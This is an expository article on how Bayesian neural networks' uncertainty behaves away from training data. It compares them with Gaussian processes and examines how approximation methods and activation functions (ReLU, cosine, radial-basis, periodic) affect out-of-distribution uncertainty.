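# Uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks away from their training data: the effects of depth, activation function and approximation

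## Bayesian neural networks, Gaussian processes and regions without data

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of single values. An ordinary trained network computes one function, whereas a BNN averages over many settings of its weights, each of which computes a somewhat different function. The disagreement among those functions at an input measures how uncertain the prediction is there. The approach goes back to the early 1990s, when MacKay derived error bars for a network's weights and outputs in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992).

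Users generally want those error bars to widen where the network had no training data. Suppose a network predicts the level of a river from rainfall, and its training data come from dry weeks and very wet weeks, but none in between. Its error bars should be wider for a moderate week and for a storm heavier than any on record. The rules of probability don't guarantee this. It depends on the number of layers, the activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input), the assumptions about the weights before training, and the method of approximation, which is needed because nobody can compute the distribution of the weights exactly for a network of realistic size.

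### From weights to predictions

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights and biases of a network, and $f_\theta$ for the function that the network computes with them. The prior $p(\theta)$ is the distribution of the weights before any data arrive, usually a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ under one setting of the weights. In regression it usually comes from the assumption that each observed outcome equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution of the weights after the data:

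$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

To predict an outcome $y_*$ at a new input $x_*$, a BNN averages over the posterior. The result is the predictive distribution:

$$p(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid\mathcal{D}}\big[p(y_*\mid x_*,\theta)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y_*\mid x_*,\theta_m).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid\mathcal{D}}$ denotes the average over the posterior. This average has no closed form for a neural network, so practitioners draw $M$ weight settings from the posterior, or an approximation to it, and average the $M$ predictions.

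A prior on a network's weights implies a prior on functions, and one that looks reasonable can produce implausible functions. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, where every weight has an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1. Under this prior, the output at the origin has a standard deviation of about 1,000, which is orders of magnitude too large for normalised data. The usual remedy is to divide the prior variance of each weight by the number of inputs to its layer, which keeps the output's standard deviation moderate however wide the layers are.

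The variance of a prediction has two parts, and only one of them concerns missing data. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, separate them with the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y_*\mid x_*,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta\mid\mathcal{D}}\big(\mathbb{E}[y_*\mid x_*,\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

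Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome that more data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the function, which more data could reduce. Both are easy to estimate from a set of sampled networks. The average of their predicted noise variances estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of their mean predictions estimates the epistemic part. Haußmann and colleagues point out that the split depends on the model. A die roll is pure noise under a model that leaves out how the die was thrown, but predictable in principle under one that includes it. Many regression experiments on BNNs assume the same noise variance at every input. The aleatoric term is then constant, so any rise in uncertainty away from the data must come from differences between the sampled networks' mean predictions.

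### Gaps between clusters and the region outside them

An input without training data nearby can lie in a gap between clusters of data, or far outside all of them. A BNN has in-between uncertainty if it is more uncertain in a gap between well-separated clusters than at the clusters themselves. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) argue in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* that a well-calibrated network should be highly uncertain both in the gaps and far outside the data. A network can easily be uncertain in one of these regions but not the other. For example, if its variance is lowest at the centre of the data and rises outwards, its error bars are wide far from the data but narrowest in the middle of the gap.

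Gaps matter most when the inputs have few dimensions, so that some points lie between others. In Bayesian optimisation, for example, a program searches for the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate, such as the accuracy of a model as a function of its training settings. The program fits a probabilistic model to the evaluations so far and uses it to pick the next point, favouring points where the predicted value is high or where the uncertainty leaves room for a high value. If the model is as certain in a gap as it is at the data, the program is less likely to evaluate points there and may never find a maximum that lies in the gap. The same problem arises with spatial data. A map of ore grades is based on samples from scattered boreholes, and nearly all of the ground lies between them. In geostatistics, Gaussian process regression, the method described below,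 is called kriging, a term that *Gaussian Process Regression* traces to work by Matheron in 1963.

Classifiers are prone to overconfidence on inputs far from their training data. A classifier uses the softmax function to turn its raw outputs into probabilities, and a single fitted function that keeps rising beyond the data gives one class a probability close to 1. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, sketch such a case and argue that averaging over a spread of functions gives a probability that better reflects the uncertainty. In their example, a post office system that sorts letters by zip code could then pass uncertain cases to a person.

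Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD), a term with no agreed mathematical definition. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, apply it to inputs that are improbable under the distribution of the training inputs or outside its support. By that definition, a point in a gap in the training data is also OOD, so a detector that relies on uncertainty can miss unfamiliar inputs in either place.

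### The same question for a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. It has no weights, so the user specifies the prior through a mean function, often zero, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, which gives the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. GPs are the natural comparison for BNNs because their uncertainty away from the data has an exact formula, and because a BNN with suitably scaled priors becomes a GP as its layers grow infinitely wide.

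Take $N$ observations $y$ with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between the new input $x_*$ and each training input. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean and variance of the function at $x_*$ are

$$\mu_* = k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

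The posterior variance at $x_*$ is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the data. This reduction depends on where the observations lie, not on their values. If $x_*$ has no correlation with any training input, $k_*$ is zero and the posterior variance equals the prior variance.

The most common kernel is the squared exponential, $k(x,x') = \exp\!\big(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2\big)$ in one dimension, where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly correlation fades with distance. It is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the difference between the two inputs, so the prior variance is the same everywhere (here, 1).

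A small case can be worked by hand. Set $\ell=1$ and suppose there are two noise-free observations, at $x=-1$ and $x=+1$. The distance between them is 2, so their prior correlation is $e^{-2}\approx 0.135$. The midpoint $x=0$ is at distance 1 from each and has correlation $e^{-1/2}\approx 0.607$ with both. Because of the symmetry, the subtracted term reduces to

$$\frac{2\,(e^{-1/2})^2}{1+e^{-2}} = \frac{0.736}{1.135} \approx 0.648,$$

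which leaves a posterior variance of about 0.35. At $x=3$ the correlations are $e^{-2}\approx 0.135$ with the nearer observation and $e^{-8}\approx 0.0003$ with the farther one. The data remove only about 0.019 of the variance, and 0.98 remains.

| Input | Distance to nearest observation | Posterior variance | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
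| 2 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The GP is uncertain both in the gap and outside it. The points $x=0$ and $x=2$ are equally far from their nearest observation, but the variance is lower at $x=0$ because it has data on both sides. Some reduction in variance within a gap is therefore correct, and the amount depends on the gap's width relative to the length scale. With the observations at −2 and +2 instead, the variance at the midpoint rises to 0.96. *Gaussian Processes*, a chapter of a textbook on Bayesian optimisation, uses the same kernel and reports that an observation is informative up to a distance of roughly 3, beyond which belief about the function is effectively the same as before the data.

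Many people have this behaviour in mind when they expect a BNN's uncertainty to reflect where its training data were. The behaviour comes from the kernel, though, and a different kernel can change it. Haußmann and colleagues fitted a GP, a BNN and other models to the same one-dimensional data. The models had similar error bars inside the training region and visibly different ones outside it, where the error bars depended mostly on the modelling assumptions.

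### Four ways to approximate the posterior

A finite BNN has no counterpart to the GP formulas, and four methods of approximation account for most of the evidence.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples from the posterior by treating the weights $\theta$ as the position of a moving particle with energy $H(\theta,r) = -\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) + \tfrac12 r^\top r$, where $r$ is an auxiliary momentum. At each iteration, HMC draws a random momentum, follows the particle's trajectory in small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for the error of the finite steps. Researchers treat HMC as the reference for the true posterior because its samples become exact in the limit of a long run. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still describes Markov chain methods in general as the gold standard.

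HMC requires a lot of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on image and text classifiers with 512 specialised processors, and one sample could take the equivalent of tens of thousands of passes through the training data. HMC is also sensitive to its step size. When they raised it from 0.00001 to 0.0005, the average acceptance probability fell from 72.2% to 12.5%. The runs did not fully converge. Separate chains agreed well on most predictions, but the distributions of some individual weights clearly differed between chains. Izmailov and colleagues also replaced the ReLU activation function, $\max(0,a)$, which has a kink at zero, with a smooth alternative because the sampler then accepted more proposals. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* (2024) addresses the same difficulty.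 HMC is a good reference for small networks but a less certain one for large networks.

Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. It picks a family of simple distributions $q(\theta)$ and searches for the member that maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big) \;\le\; \log p(\mathcal{D}).$$

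The expectation is higher when $q$ favours weights that fit the data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and here it penalises departures from the prior. Maximising the ELBO is equivalent to minimising the divergence from $q$ to the true posterior. Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) restricts $q$ to independent Gaussians, one for each weight. A network with one input, 50 hidden units and one output has 151 weights and biases, so MFVI fits 302 numbers, a mean and a variance for each. A Gaussian with all the covariances would need 11,627, and this number grows with the square of the number of weights and biases.

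Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training to prevent overfitting, and users normally switch it off afterwards. In Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Ghahramani leave it on. They run the same input through the network many times, with different units set to zero each time, and take the mean of the outputs as the prediction. The predictive variance is the variance of the outputs plus a constant for noise. They derive this procedure as variational inference with a family in which whole columns of the weight matrices are randomly zero, although Foong and colleagues note in their paper on expressiveness that the dropout objective is not strictly an ELBO. The method is convenient because it works on any network already trained with dropout.

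The Laplace approximation also starts from a trained network. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, describe it in three steps: train the network in the ordinary way to find the most probable weights $\theta_{\mathrm{MAP}}$, fit a Gaussian centred there, and use the Gaussian to make predictions. The covariance of the Gaussian is the inverse of the curvature of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$,

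$$\Sigma = \big(\nabla^2_\theta\,\mathcal{L}\,\big|_{\theta_{\mathrm{MAP}}}\big)^{-1},$$

so that weights can vary widely in directions where the loss is flat and hardly at all where it is steep. The full matrix is too large for big networks. Common economies keep only its diagonal, approximate it in blocks, or treat only the last layer as uncertain. Software such as *laplax* (2025) applies the method to existing networks.

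Predictions from a Laplace approximation can come from sampled weights or from a linearised network. Linearisation replaces the network with its tangent at $\theta_{\mathrm{MAP}}$, and the epistemic variance at $x_*$ becomes $g(x_*)^\top \Sigma\, g(x_*)$, where $g(x_*)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Although linearisation is a further approximation, it did much better than sampling, which fitted the data badly, in the regression tests of Foong and colleagues' workshop paper on in-between uncertainty.

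According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), MacKay's 1992 work was the first extensive study of the Laplace method for these networks. MacKay observed that uncertainty rose away from the data only when the approximation used a full-covariance Gaussian, not when it treated the weights as independent. Foong and colleagues cite this observation and note that MacKay did not explain it in detail.

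A straight line shows why covariance might matter. Let $f(x)=a+bx$, and suppose we observe without noise that $f(1)=0$. Every line through that point has $b=-a$. If $a$ has variance $V$ and $b=-a$, the variance of the line at $x$ is $V(1-x)^2$, which is zero at the observation and grows on both sides. If $a$ and $b$ are independent, the variance at the observation is the sum of their variances. This is zero only if both variances are zero, and then the line is certain everywhere. A network has many more parameters, but Foong and colleagues give essentially this argument for gaps in the data. For sampled functions to agree at the data points and disagree between them, a change in one weight has to cancel the effect of a change in another at those points.

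### Three possible causes of bad uncertainty

A BNN may be overconfident in a region without training data because of its model and prior, because the approximating family contains no good approximation to the posterior, or because the optimiser or sampler fails to find a good approximation. These causes have different remedies, so choosing a remedy requires evidence of which cause is responsible.

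If the overconfidence comes from the model and prior, exact inference will be overconfident too. D'Angelo and Henning give the example of a model that contains only two candidate functions, which differ at every input. Data from a small region are enough to identify the right one, and the model then has no epistemic uncertainty anywhere. The same happens if a straight line replaces the GP in the example with two observations. The two noise-free points determine the line completely, so the variance is zero in the gap and at any distance outside it. This certainty is justified under the assumption that the function is a straight line. A better sampler would not change it, and only a different architecture or prior could help.

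The other causes come from the approximation. Foong and colleagues set two conditions for success. The approximating family must contain a good approximation to the posterior, and the method must select it. They judge an approximation by its predictions, since an error in the distribution of the weights is harmless if the resulting distribution over functions is right. They prove that independent Gaussians and dropout do not meet the first condition for some shallow networks. Even when the family contains a good approximation, an optimiser can stop before reaching it, or the ELBO can be higher for another member. A sampler is not restricted to a narrow family, but it can stop too early or stay in one part of the posterior.

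Experiments can separate these causes by holding the model and prior fixed and changing only the inference method. If HMC or an exact GP calculation gives wide error bars in a gap between data points where MFVI gives narrow ones, the prior did not cause the narrow ones. Another test is to fit the approximating family directly to a chosen variance curve, without using the ELBO. If that also fails, the family is probably too restrictive, though only a proof can rule out poor optimisation.

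Tests that score only the final predictions are harder to interpret. Izmailov and colleagues warn that strong benchmark performance does not imply an accurate approximation to the true Bayesian average. Errors can also offset each other. Foong and colleagues acknowledge that an unreasonable prior combined with poor inference might produce uncertainty that is useful in practice but has little to do with the exact posterior.

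## Exact calculations for infinitely wide networks: the activation function

As the hidden layer of a BNN grows infinitely wide, the network becomes a GP, so the formula for a GP's posterior variance gives the network's uncertainty exactly. Because this calculation uses no sampler or approximating family, any overconfidence in an infinitely wide network must come from its model and prior. For a given weight prior, the GP's kernel depends on the activation function. Away from the data, the uncertainty grows without limit with some common activation functions and vanishes with others.

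### From a wide layer to a Gaussian process

Neal (1996), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, derived the limit for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the layer has $H$ units and the network computes

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\,h(x;u_j).$$

Here $h(x;u_j)$ is the output of hidden unit $j$, $u_j$ contains the unit's incoming weights and bias, $v_j$ is its weight to the output, and $b$ is the output bias. Under the prior, the $u_j$, the $v_j$ and $b$ are all independent. Each $v_j$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma_v^2$, $b$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma_b^2$, and every $u_j$ has the same distribution.

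The prior mean of $f(x)$ is zero because $b$ and the $v_j$ have mean zero. To find the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, multiply out $f(x)f(x')$ and take the average. Each product of two different units contains a factor $v_iv_j$, which averages to zero because the two weights are independent. Only the bias and $H$ identical terms remain:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x')] = \sigma_b^2 + H\sigma_v^2\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[h(x;u)\,h(x';u)\big].$$

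This would grow with $H$ if $\sigma_v^2$ were fixed. Dividing the weight variance by the width, so that $\sigma_v^2 = A/H$ for some constant $A$, removes the problem and gives the kernel

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + A\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[h(x;u)\,h(x';u)\big].$$

At any input, the output is the bias plus a sum of $H$ small, independent terms with the same distribution. If each term has finite variance, the sum becomes Gaussian as $H$ grows, by the central limit theorem. By the multivariate version of the theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, which is the definition of a GP.

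The activation function enters the kernel only through $h$. Two inputs have a high covariance if a randomly drawn unit tends to give similar outputs for both. Neal (1994) showed that the functions in the infinite-width limit can be smooth or as jagged as Brownian motion, depending on the activation function and the prior on the incoming weights.

The result has exceptions. Neal obtained different limits when the output weights came from certain heavy-tailed distributions. Williams added in *Computing with infinite networks* that the variances in the prior must be fixed numbers. If $\sigma_v^2$ is uncertain, all the units share the same unknown value, so they are no longer independent and the central limit theorem does not apply.

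Williams expected a finite network's prior to approach the GP at a rate of $1/\sqrt{H}$. In experiments with one input and S-shaped activation functions, finite networks generally needed hundreds of hidden units to predict about as well as the GP, though ten were sometimes enough.

### ReLU, cosine and radial-basis units

The kernels below leave out the output bias because it adds the same constant to every covariance. Each incoming weight has a Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma_u^2$, and each hidden bias has a Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma_a^2$. The total inputs to a hidden unit at $x$ and $x'$ then have covariance $c(x,x') = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_u^2\,x^\top x'$.

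For ReLU units, the average over $u$ has a closed form, which D'Angelo and Henning use in their calculations:

$$k(x,x') = \frac{A}{2\pi}\sqrt{c(x,x)\,c(x',x')}\;\big(\sin\vartheta + (\pi-\vartheta)\cos\vartheta\big), \qquad \cos\vartheta = \frac{c(x,x')}{\sqrt{c(x,x)\,c(x',x')}}.$$

When $x'=x$, the angle $\vartheta$ is zero and the prior variance is $\tfrac{A}{2}(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_u^2\|x\|^2)$, which grows with the square of the distance from the origin. A ReLU unit is flat on one side of its kink and linear on the other. Far from the origin, beyond nearly all the kinks, the sampled functions are almost straight lines with different slopes, so they keep moving apart.

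A network of cosine units might seem bound to produce periodic functions. Pearce, Tsuchida and colleagues (2019), in *Expressive Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that it does not. The product of two cosines is half the cosine of their difference plus half the cosine of their sum, and averaging over Gaussian weights and biases gives

$$k(x,x') = \frac{A}{2}\left[\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\sigma_u^2\|x-x'\|^2}{2}\Big) + \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\sigma_u^2\|x+x'\|^2}{2} - 2\sigma_a^2\Big)\right].$$

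The first term is the squared exponential kernel. Each unit is periodic with its own random frequency, so the sum of many units has no common period. The second term is negligible except near the origin, and the prior variance is close to $A/2$ everywhere.

A radial-basis unit responds most strongly at a centre $\mu$ and less with distance from it: $h(x;\mu)=\exp(-\|x-\mu\|^2/2\sigma_g^2)$. Williams gave the centres a Gaussian prior around the origin with variance $\sigma_\mu^2$. For inputs with $d$ dimensions, the kernel is

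$$k(x,x') = A\Big(\frac{\sigma_g}{\sigma_m}\Big)^{d} \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x\|^2}{2\sigma_m^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x'\|^2}{2\sigma_m^2}\Big),$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ is the sum of $\sigma_g^2$ and twice $\sigma_\mu^2$. The middle factor is a squared exponential kernel with length scale $\sigma_s = \sigma_g\sigma_m/\sigma_\mu$. The outer two factors make the prior variance shrink in proportion to $\exp(-\|x\|^2/\sigma_m^2)$. Few units have centres far from the origin, so every sampled function is close to zero there.

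The example with two noise-free observations at −1 and +1 shows how these differences carry over to the posterior. In the table, $A$ and all the other variances are 1. The scales of the three kernels are arbitrary, so it is useful to compare different inputs under the same kernel.

| Input | ReLU: prior variance | ReLU: posterior variance | Cosine: prior variance | Cosine: posterior variance | Radial-basis: prior variance | Radial-basis: posterior variance |
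|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mid-gap) | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 50.50 | 15.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three networks have in-between uncertainty, since their variance is zero at the observations and positive between them. Outside the data, they behave differently. The cosine network's variance returns to its prior value, as it does for a GP with the squared exponential kernel. The ReLU network's variance keeps growing. The radial-basis network's variance is lower at 3 than in the middle of the gap, and at 10 the network predicts zero with no variance.

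For ReLU units, the uncertainty in a gap also depends on where the gap is. When the observations move from −1 and +1 to 9 and 11, the posterior variance at the midpoint falls from 0.07 to about 0.00001, even though the prior variance at the new midpoint is 50.5. A squared exponential kernel would give 0.35 in both places. The difference again comes from the position of the kinks. A unit with incoming weight $w$ and bias $a$ has its kink at $-a/w$, and with standard Gaussian priors half of all kinks lie between −1 and 1 but only 0.6% between 9 and 11. With almost no kinks between the observations, nearly every sampled function is a straight line there, and two points determine a straight line. Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021), in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, likewise note that the nonlinearity of ReLU, step and S-shaped activations is concentrated around the origin.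 Shifting all the inputs by the same amount before training therefore changes the error bars, even though the distances between the points stay the same.

Even with a constant prior variance, a network's uncertainty returns to its prior level far from the data only if the correlation between its outputs there and at the data fades with distance. Williams also derived the kernel for an S-shaped unit, the error function. Far from the origin, its prior variance levels off, and the correlation between the outputs at two inputs is approximately $1-2\phi/\pi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the inputs as seen from the origin. The outputs at two distant inputs in the same direction ($\phi=0$) are therefore almost perfectly correlated, however far apart the inputs are. One distant observation then largely determines the function at other distant points in that direction.

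### Matérn and periodic activations

Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020), in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, worked in the other direction, from a kernel with the desired behaviour to an activation function. They started from the Matérn family of stationary kernels, which spatial statisticians often use. A parameter $\nu$ sets the smoothness of functions drawn from the Gaussian process. At $\nu=1/2$ they are continuous but jagged, and as $\nu$ tends to infinity the kernel approaches the squared exponential.

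Their derivation uses the spectral density of the kernel, its Fourier transform, which describes how much each frequency contributes to the functions. In one dimension the Matérn spectral density is, up to a constant, the squared magnitude of a simpler function $G$:

$$S(\omega) \propto |G(\omega)|^2, \qquad G(\omega) = \frac{1}{(\lambda+i\omega)^{\nu+1/2}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sqrt{2\nu}}{\ell}.$$

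Transforming $G$ back gives an activation function that is proportional to $z^{\nu-1/2}e^{-\lambda z}$ for positive $z$ and zero for negative $z$. For $\nu=3/2$, it rises from zero to a peak and then decays, so each hidden unit produces a bump at a position set by its bias.

With Gaussian biases, however, most of the bumps lie near the origin. For incoming weights of +1 or −1, the resulting kernel is

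$$k(x,x') \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma_m^2}\Big)\,k_{\text{Matérn}}(x-x')\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_m^2}\Big), \qquad \sigma_m^2 = 2\sigma_a^2+\ell^2.$$

This is local stationarity, meaning that the kernel behaves like a stationary one near the origin but decays further out, as the radial-basis kernel does. If $\ell$ and $\sigma_a$ are both 1, the prior variance at $x=3$ is 5% of its value at the origin. Raising $\sigma_a$ to 10 increases this to 96%. Meronen and colleagues argued in 2020 that local stationarity helps with OOD inputs. Their 2021 paper adds, however, that the uncertainty drops to zero far enough from the training data. Whether a locally stationary network is uncertain about an unfamiliar input therefore depends on the width of its bias prior.

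A wider prior spreads the units more thinly, so a finite network needs more of them. Williams also pointed out that, for radial-basis units, an infinitely wide prior on the centres would make the kernel fully stationary, but $A$ would have to become infinite too, and the limit would then no longer be a GP.

Periodic activation functions avoid this problem because a periodic unit never dies away. In the simplest construction of the 2021 paper, each unit computes $\sqrt2\sin(wx+a)$, with the bias $a$ uniform over a full period from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. The product of the unit's outputs at two inputs is

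$$2\sin(wx+a)\sin(wx'+a) = \cos\big(w(x-x')\big) - \cos\big(w(x+x')+2a\big).$$

Averaging over the bias removes the second term, because a cosine averages to zero over a whole number of periods. With $A=1$, the kernel is

$$k(x,x') = \int p(w)\cos\big(w(x-x')\big)\,dw.$$

The kernel depends only on $x-x'$, so it is stationary over the whole line, and the prior variance is exactly 1 everywhere. The cosine network of Pearce and colleagues would also have an exactly stationary kernel if its biases were uniform instead of Gaussian.

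The integral is also the Fourier transform of the weight prior. By Bochner's theorem, every continuous stationary kernel is the Fourier transform of a non-negative measure over frequencies, and where that measure has a density, Meronen and colleagues obtain

$$p(w) = \frac{1}{2\pi}S(w).$$

Choosing a prior for the incoming weights is therefore the same as choosing a stationary kernel. A Gaussian weight prior gives the squared exponential kernel, and a Student-t prior with $2\nu$ degrees of freedom gives the Matérn kernel with smoothness $\nu$. Large weights correspond to high frequencies, so priors with heavier tails produce rougher functions. The correspondence is exact for sine units and approximate for two piecewise-linear ones, a triangle wave and a periodic version of ReLU.

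The correlation fades with distance if the weight prior has a density, as the Gaussian and Student-t priors do, because the contributions of the different frequencies cancel at long range. Stationarity alone is not enough. A prior that allows only whole multiples of one frequency also gives a stationary kernel, but every function it produces is periodic, so the correlation does not fade.

### Posterior variance as a density estimate

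D'Angelo and Henning compared several kernels using exact GP regression. They drew 20 training points from two Gaussians in the plane, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), and mapped the posterior standard deviation over the surrounding area. With the squared exponential kernel, uncertainty was low around the two clusters and high everywhere else. The cosine kernel gave nearly the same map. The radial-basis kernel gave a similar map near the data, but its uncertainty fell towards the edges of the map. With the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network, uncertainty did not follow the location of the data. The networks all fitted the training task well, so these differences could not be detected from their accuracy on it. HMC on finite networks produced similar maps.

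To explain the success of the squared exponential kernel, they rewrite the posterior variance as

$$\sigma_*^2 = k(x_*,x_*) - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i), \qquad \beta_i(x_*) = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\big]_{ij}\,k(x_*,x_j).$$

The first term is constant for a stationary kernel. The sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which places a bump on each training point and adds up the bumps to estimate the density of the inputs. Loosely speaking, the posterior variance is a constant minus the density of the training inputs.

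The comparison is only approximate. The coefficients $\beta_i$ can be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning state that they never are. With noise-free observations at −1 and +1 and a length scale of 1, the coefficient of the observation at −1 is about −0.02 for a prediction at $x=3$, though its effect on the variance is tiny. More importantly, the variance depends much more on whether there are data nearby than on how many there are. With a prior variance of 1 and their noise variance of 0.02, a single observation lowers the variance at its own location to about 0.02. Another 99 at the same place lower it only to 0.0002, whereas a density estimate would count all 100 equally. The variance can therefore be used to detect inputs outside the region of the data, but it is a poor guide to how common an input is within it.

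For the ReLU kernel, the analogy fails for two reasons. The prior variance is not constant, so a high or low posterior variance may have little to do with the data. Kernel values also have no consistent relation to the distance between points, so the sum is not a set of bumps around the training inputs. The effect is visible in a second dataset of 50 points on two concentric rings, with no data in the centre or between the rings. D'Angelo and Henning report that ReLU networks did not show the high uncertainty in these gaps that a detector would need, but the squared exponential kernel and the radial-basis network did.

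The squared exponential kernel's advantage in the plane did not extend to images. A further exact calculation used GPs trained to distinguish two handwritten digits, and tested whether their posterior standard deviation was higher for pictures of clothing than for digits. The one-layer ReLU kernel had an AUROC of 0.995, where AUROC is the probability that a random clothing image has a higher standard deviation than a random test digit. The squared exponential kernel scored between 0.893 and 0.990, depending on its length scale. Distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how similar two images are, and some clothing images were closer to the training data than some test digits were.

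### Better predictions with less uncertainty outside the data

A prior that improves predictions can also remove uncertainty outside the data. D'Angelo and Henning show this with 35 noisy observations of a sine function, at inputs between 0 and 12.5. They fitted one GP with the squared exponential kernel and another with a periodic kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{2\sin^2(\pi(x-x')/p)}{\ell^2}\Big),$$

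where $p$ is the period. Inputs a whole number of periods apart have a correlation of 1 under this kernel, so an observation at $x$ is as informative about $x+100p$ as about $x$ itself.

| Prior | Mean squared error on test data | Log marginal likelihood | Uncertainty outside the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.029 ± 0.016 | −27.6 | rises |
| Periodic | 0.014 ± 0.008 | −23.5 | stays low |

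The periodic prior halved the average test error, and the difference in log marginal likelihood means that the training data were roughly 60 times more probable under it. Choosing between the two priors by either measure would therefore select the one whose uncertainty cannot be used to detect inputs outside the training range. A BNN can also have this prior. Pearce and colleagues obtain this kind of kernel by replacing the input $x$ with $\cos(2\pi x/p)$ and $\sin(2\pi x/p)$ and passing both to a layer of radial-basis units.

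D'Angelo and Henning conclude that generalisation and OOD detection can conflict. In this example, they conflict because the periodic kernel encodes a pattern that repeats forever. Many real patterns, such as seasonal ones, repeat only approximately, and multiplying the periodic kernel by a squared exponential one expresses that weaker belief. If the second kernel has a length scale of three periods, a noise-free observation reduces a prior variance of 1 to about 0.11 one period away but leaves it almost unchanged ten periods away. The product therefore keeps much of the benefit of periodicity near the data, while uncertainty still grows far away. Pearce and colleagues show that a network can produce such a product by multiplying the outputs of paired hidden units. The conflict remains when a belief has to apply everywhere, which is not the case for many useful beliefs.

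### Low uncertainty under a believed prior

D'Angelo and Henning argue more generally that Bayesian inference has no intrinsic connection to OOD detection. In their example with two candidate functions, a model can quickly become certain everywhere. If the functions differ by one standard deviation of the noise at every input, 20 observations from one small region typically favour the true function by about 22,000 to 1.

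A neural network can have this problem even though it can represent far more than two functions. With enough units, the radial-basis network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, yet under its prior the function's value far from the origin is certain. The uncertainty depends on how much probability the prior gives to functions that agree at the data and differ elsewhere, not on whether the network can represent them.

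The form of the posterior also supports their conclusion. It combines the prior on the weights with the probability of each outcome given its input, but doesn't model how the inputs are distributed. Any link between uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs must therefore come from the prior, as it does with the squared exponential kernel.

A defender of Bayesian inference can reply that low uncertainty far from the data is correct if one believes the prior. Someone who knows that a function is periodic should be confident about its value many periods away, even if nobody has measured it there. On this view, the posterior describes how well the data determine the function, whereas OOD detection is meant to identify unusual inputs, whose outcomes may still be predictable.

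The reply is sound for the periodic example, where the prior expresses real knowledge, but much weaker for standard networks. Pearce and colleagues observe that people usually take an architecture that works well without Bayesian inference and place distributions over its weights. Few of them would claim to believe that a function has most of its bends near the origin, as a one-layer ReLU prior implies, or that it is known in advance to be zero far away, as the radial-basis prior implies. If nobody holds these beliefs, the resulting certainty is unjustified, even though the inference is exact. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, therefore urge care in describing the safety benefits of BNNs to their users.

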